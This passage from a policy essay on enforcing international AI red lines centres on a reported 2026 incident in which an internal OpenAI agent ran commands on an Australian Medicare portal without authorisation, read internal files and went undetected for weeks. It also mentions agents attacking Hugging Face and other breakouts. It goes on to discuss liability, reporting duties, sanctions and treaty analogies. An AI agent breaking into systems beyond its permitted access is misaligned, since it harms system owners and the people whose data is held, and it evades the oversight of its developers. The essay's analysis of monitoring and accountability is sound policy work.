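The proposal would do much less to identify violations. The index would draw on what participants already publish or choose to contribute, and each would keep control of its own data. Participants would not use it to exchange warnings during an attack. The Paris Peace Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for recording an incident as AI-related, and expects the combined data to reveal trends more than to settle individual cases. A verification body would need the power to demand records, including from unwilling companies.

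### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia tested how well the existing arrangements work when the company involved does not deny what happened. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

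Neither Australian officials nor OpenAI noticed at the time that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days afterwards, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

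OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify Australia. On 10 September it emailed a public tip line at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it only nine days after the email. OpenAI had a more direct route to the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

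OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the case is discouraging for enforcing a red line. The victim missed the intrusion, and attribution was easy only because OpenAI searched its own records and disclosed what had happened. If a criminal had done the same with a private copy of an open-weight model, Australia might never have found out. Rules on customers' access would not have helped, because the agent was OpenAI's own.

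Detection inside companies may be improving. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports testimony from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this let OpenAI inform New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Australia has no independent way to check either company's statements.

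### Responsibility when nobody intended the intrusion

The Medicare breach is hard to prosecute because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to enter a computer and knew they had no permission. The agent is not a legal person, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to break in. HeadTopics reports that no current Australian law was broken. That may be right, but the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

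The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If the AI offence worked the same way, prosecutors would have to prove that the agent broke in, but not that a manager intended it. The company could defend itself by showing that it had isolated and monitored the agent properly. This seems a fair division of the burden, because only the company has the relevant records. Courts would need technical standards, however, to decide what was adequate.

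Between states, responsibility depends on whose agent it was. A government is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and intelligence services even when they exceed their orders, so it would find it hard to avoid responsibility for a military agent that shut down a foreign hospital by mistake, unless the rule in question required intent, as the UN norm on critical infrastructure seems to. A private company's acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the company follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. Nothing published suggests that the US government directed the Medicare agent, so the United States was probably not responsible for the intrusion itself.

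A state may still have duties over attacks from its territory that it did not carry out. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It also held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Applied to AI, the same rule would require a government that learned of a company's runaway agent to warn the victim and take reasonable steps to stop the attack. A contact point like the planned US-China incident channel would make the warning easier to deliver.

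Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan say it does, but the United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support such a rule. Even if the duty applies, it depends on what a government knows. A government that requires no reports from its AI companies can honestly say it knew nothing, which is a good reason for a treaty on red lines to require reporting.

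### Reporting incidents

Reporting to governments was voluntary in the Medicare case. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The recommendation on reporting is more cautious than his promise. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it as advising the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and notes that the review's findings remain secret.

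The United States has several separate reporting rules. A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it covers the victims of attacks, not AI developers. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a breach that exposed health statistics and hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

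President Trump's AI task force discussed incident reporting on 12 November. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for how developers should report safety incidents. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. They announced no deadline or penalty. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire the following month, so part of the work was to preserve existing protections.

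Protecting those who report is sensible, since a utility that expects a lawsuit will say as little as possible. Australia also plans to shield developers from some penalties if they report on time. But a deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. If a 72-hour rule had applied from when OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, Australia would have learned of it about 26 days sooner, but still almost two months after the intrusion. The Standard adds that AI companies disclosed some of this year's breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents, because companies that monitor their agents less will find fewer incidents to report.

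### Punishment and its record

Governments most often respond to attacks on infrastructure with sanctions and criminal charges. Sanctions freeze assets and restrict travel, which matters little to an intelligence officer who keeps his savings at home. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over attacks that included the Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya. None is known to have stood trial. The same unit tried to cut power in Ukraine again in April 2022 and, according to the security company Mandiant, caused a blackout there in October 2022. Russia and Ukraine were at full-scale war by then, so these attacks are weak evidence about whether sanctions work in peacetime, but they show that the unit could still attack.

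Punishing criminal hackers has worked better when the country they live in cooperates. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of them was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and the cooperation collapsed. An agreement that obliged states to prosecute or extradite attackers could make such help less dependent on relations between governments, but it could not force a government to arrest hackers it finds useful.

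A victim state may also take countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's violation. It might disable the servers of the military unit that attacked it. Countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply with the law, and must not involve force. They also require confident attribution, because a government that disables the wrong country's servers has itself broken the law. If a gang acted alone, the victim could take countermeasures against the gang's home state only if that state had broken a duty, such as the disputed duty to act against known attackers. In a grave emergency, a government might instead plead necessity, which does not depend on who carried out the attack but has very strict conditions.

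Market access is the strongest tool against companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and lets the European Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A company that wants European customers has to take these penalties seriously even if its own government does not. The IDAIS scientists proposed a similar measure for countries, making their access to global markets depend on their own rules. That would be much harder to impose on the United States or China, because the countries excluding them would lose access to most frontier models. Neither measure works against a criminal who has downloaded a copy of a model.

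### The Biological Weapons Convention comparison

Opponents of red lines often argue that a rule nobody can verify is worthless. Supporters reply that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and is still valuable. Almost every state belongs to it, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. Years of talks on an inspection system failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A member can complain to the Security Council, where Russia, China or the United States could veto any action against itself.

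Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention show how much can go undetected. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials were suspicious but could not prove otherwise. Defectors revealed the scale of the programme from 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Although the norm against biological weapons had not stopped the programme, it may have helped at that point by giving the defectors a crime to expose and Yeltsin a standard to return to.

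For a conduct ban, the 1925 Geneva Protocol is a closer comparison. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many countries joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. It had no inspectors. Italy, which had joined, used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used both kinds of weapon in China. Yet the European armies of the Second World War largely refrained from using gas in battle, although each had large stocks. Fear of retaliation probably explains more of that restraint than the treaty does, but the treaty helped by making clear which act would bring retaliation. A ban on attacking power grids could work similarly between states that can retaliate, even without perfect verification.

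The argument that unverifiable rules are worthless is stronger against a capability ban, because a model is easier to hide than a weapons programme. The Soviet programme required laboratories, factories and tens of thousands of workers, yet its full extent stayed hidden for most of two decades. To keep a forbidden model, a government would need to hide only a few drives and enough chips to run it.
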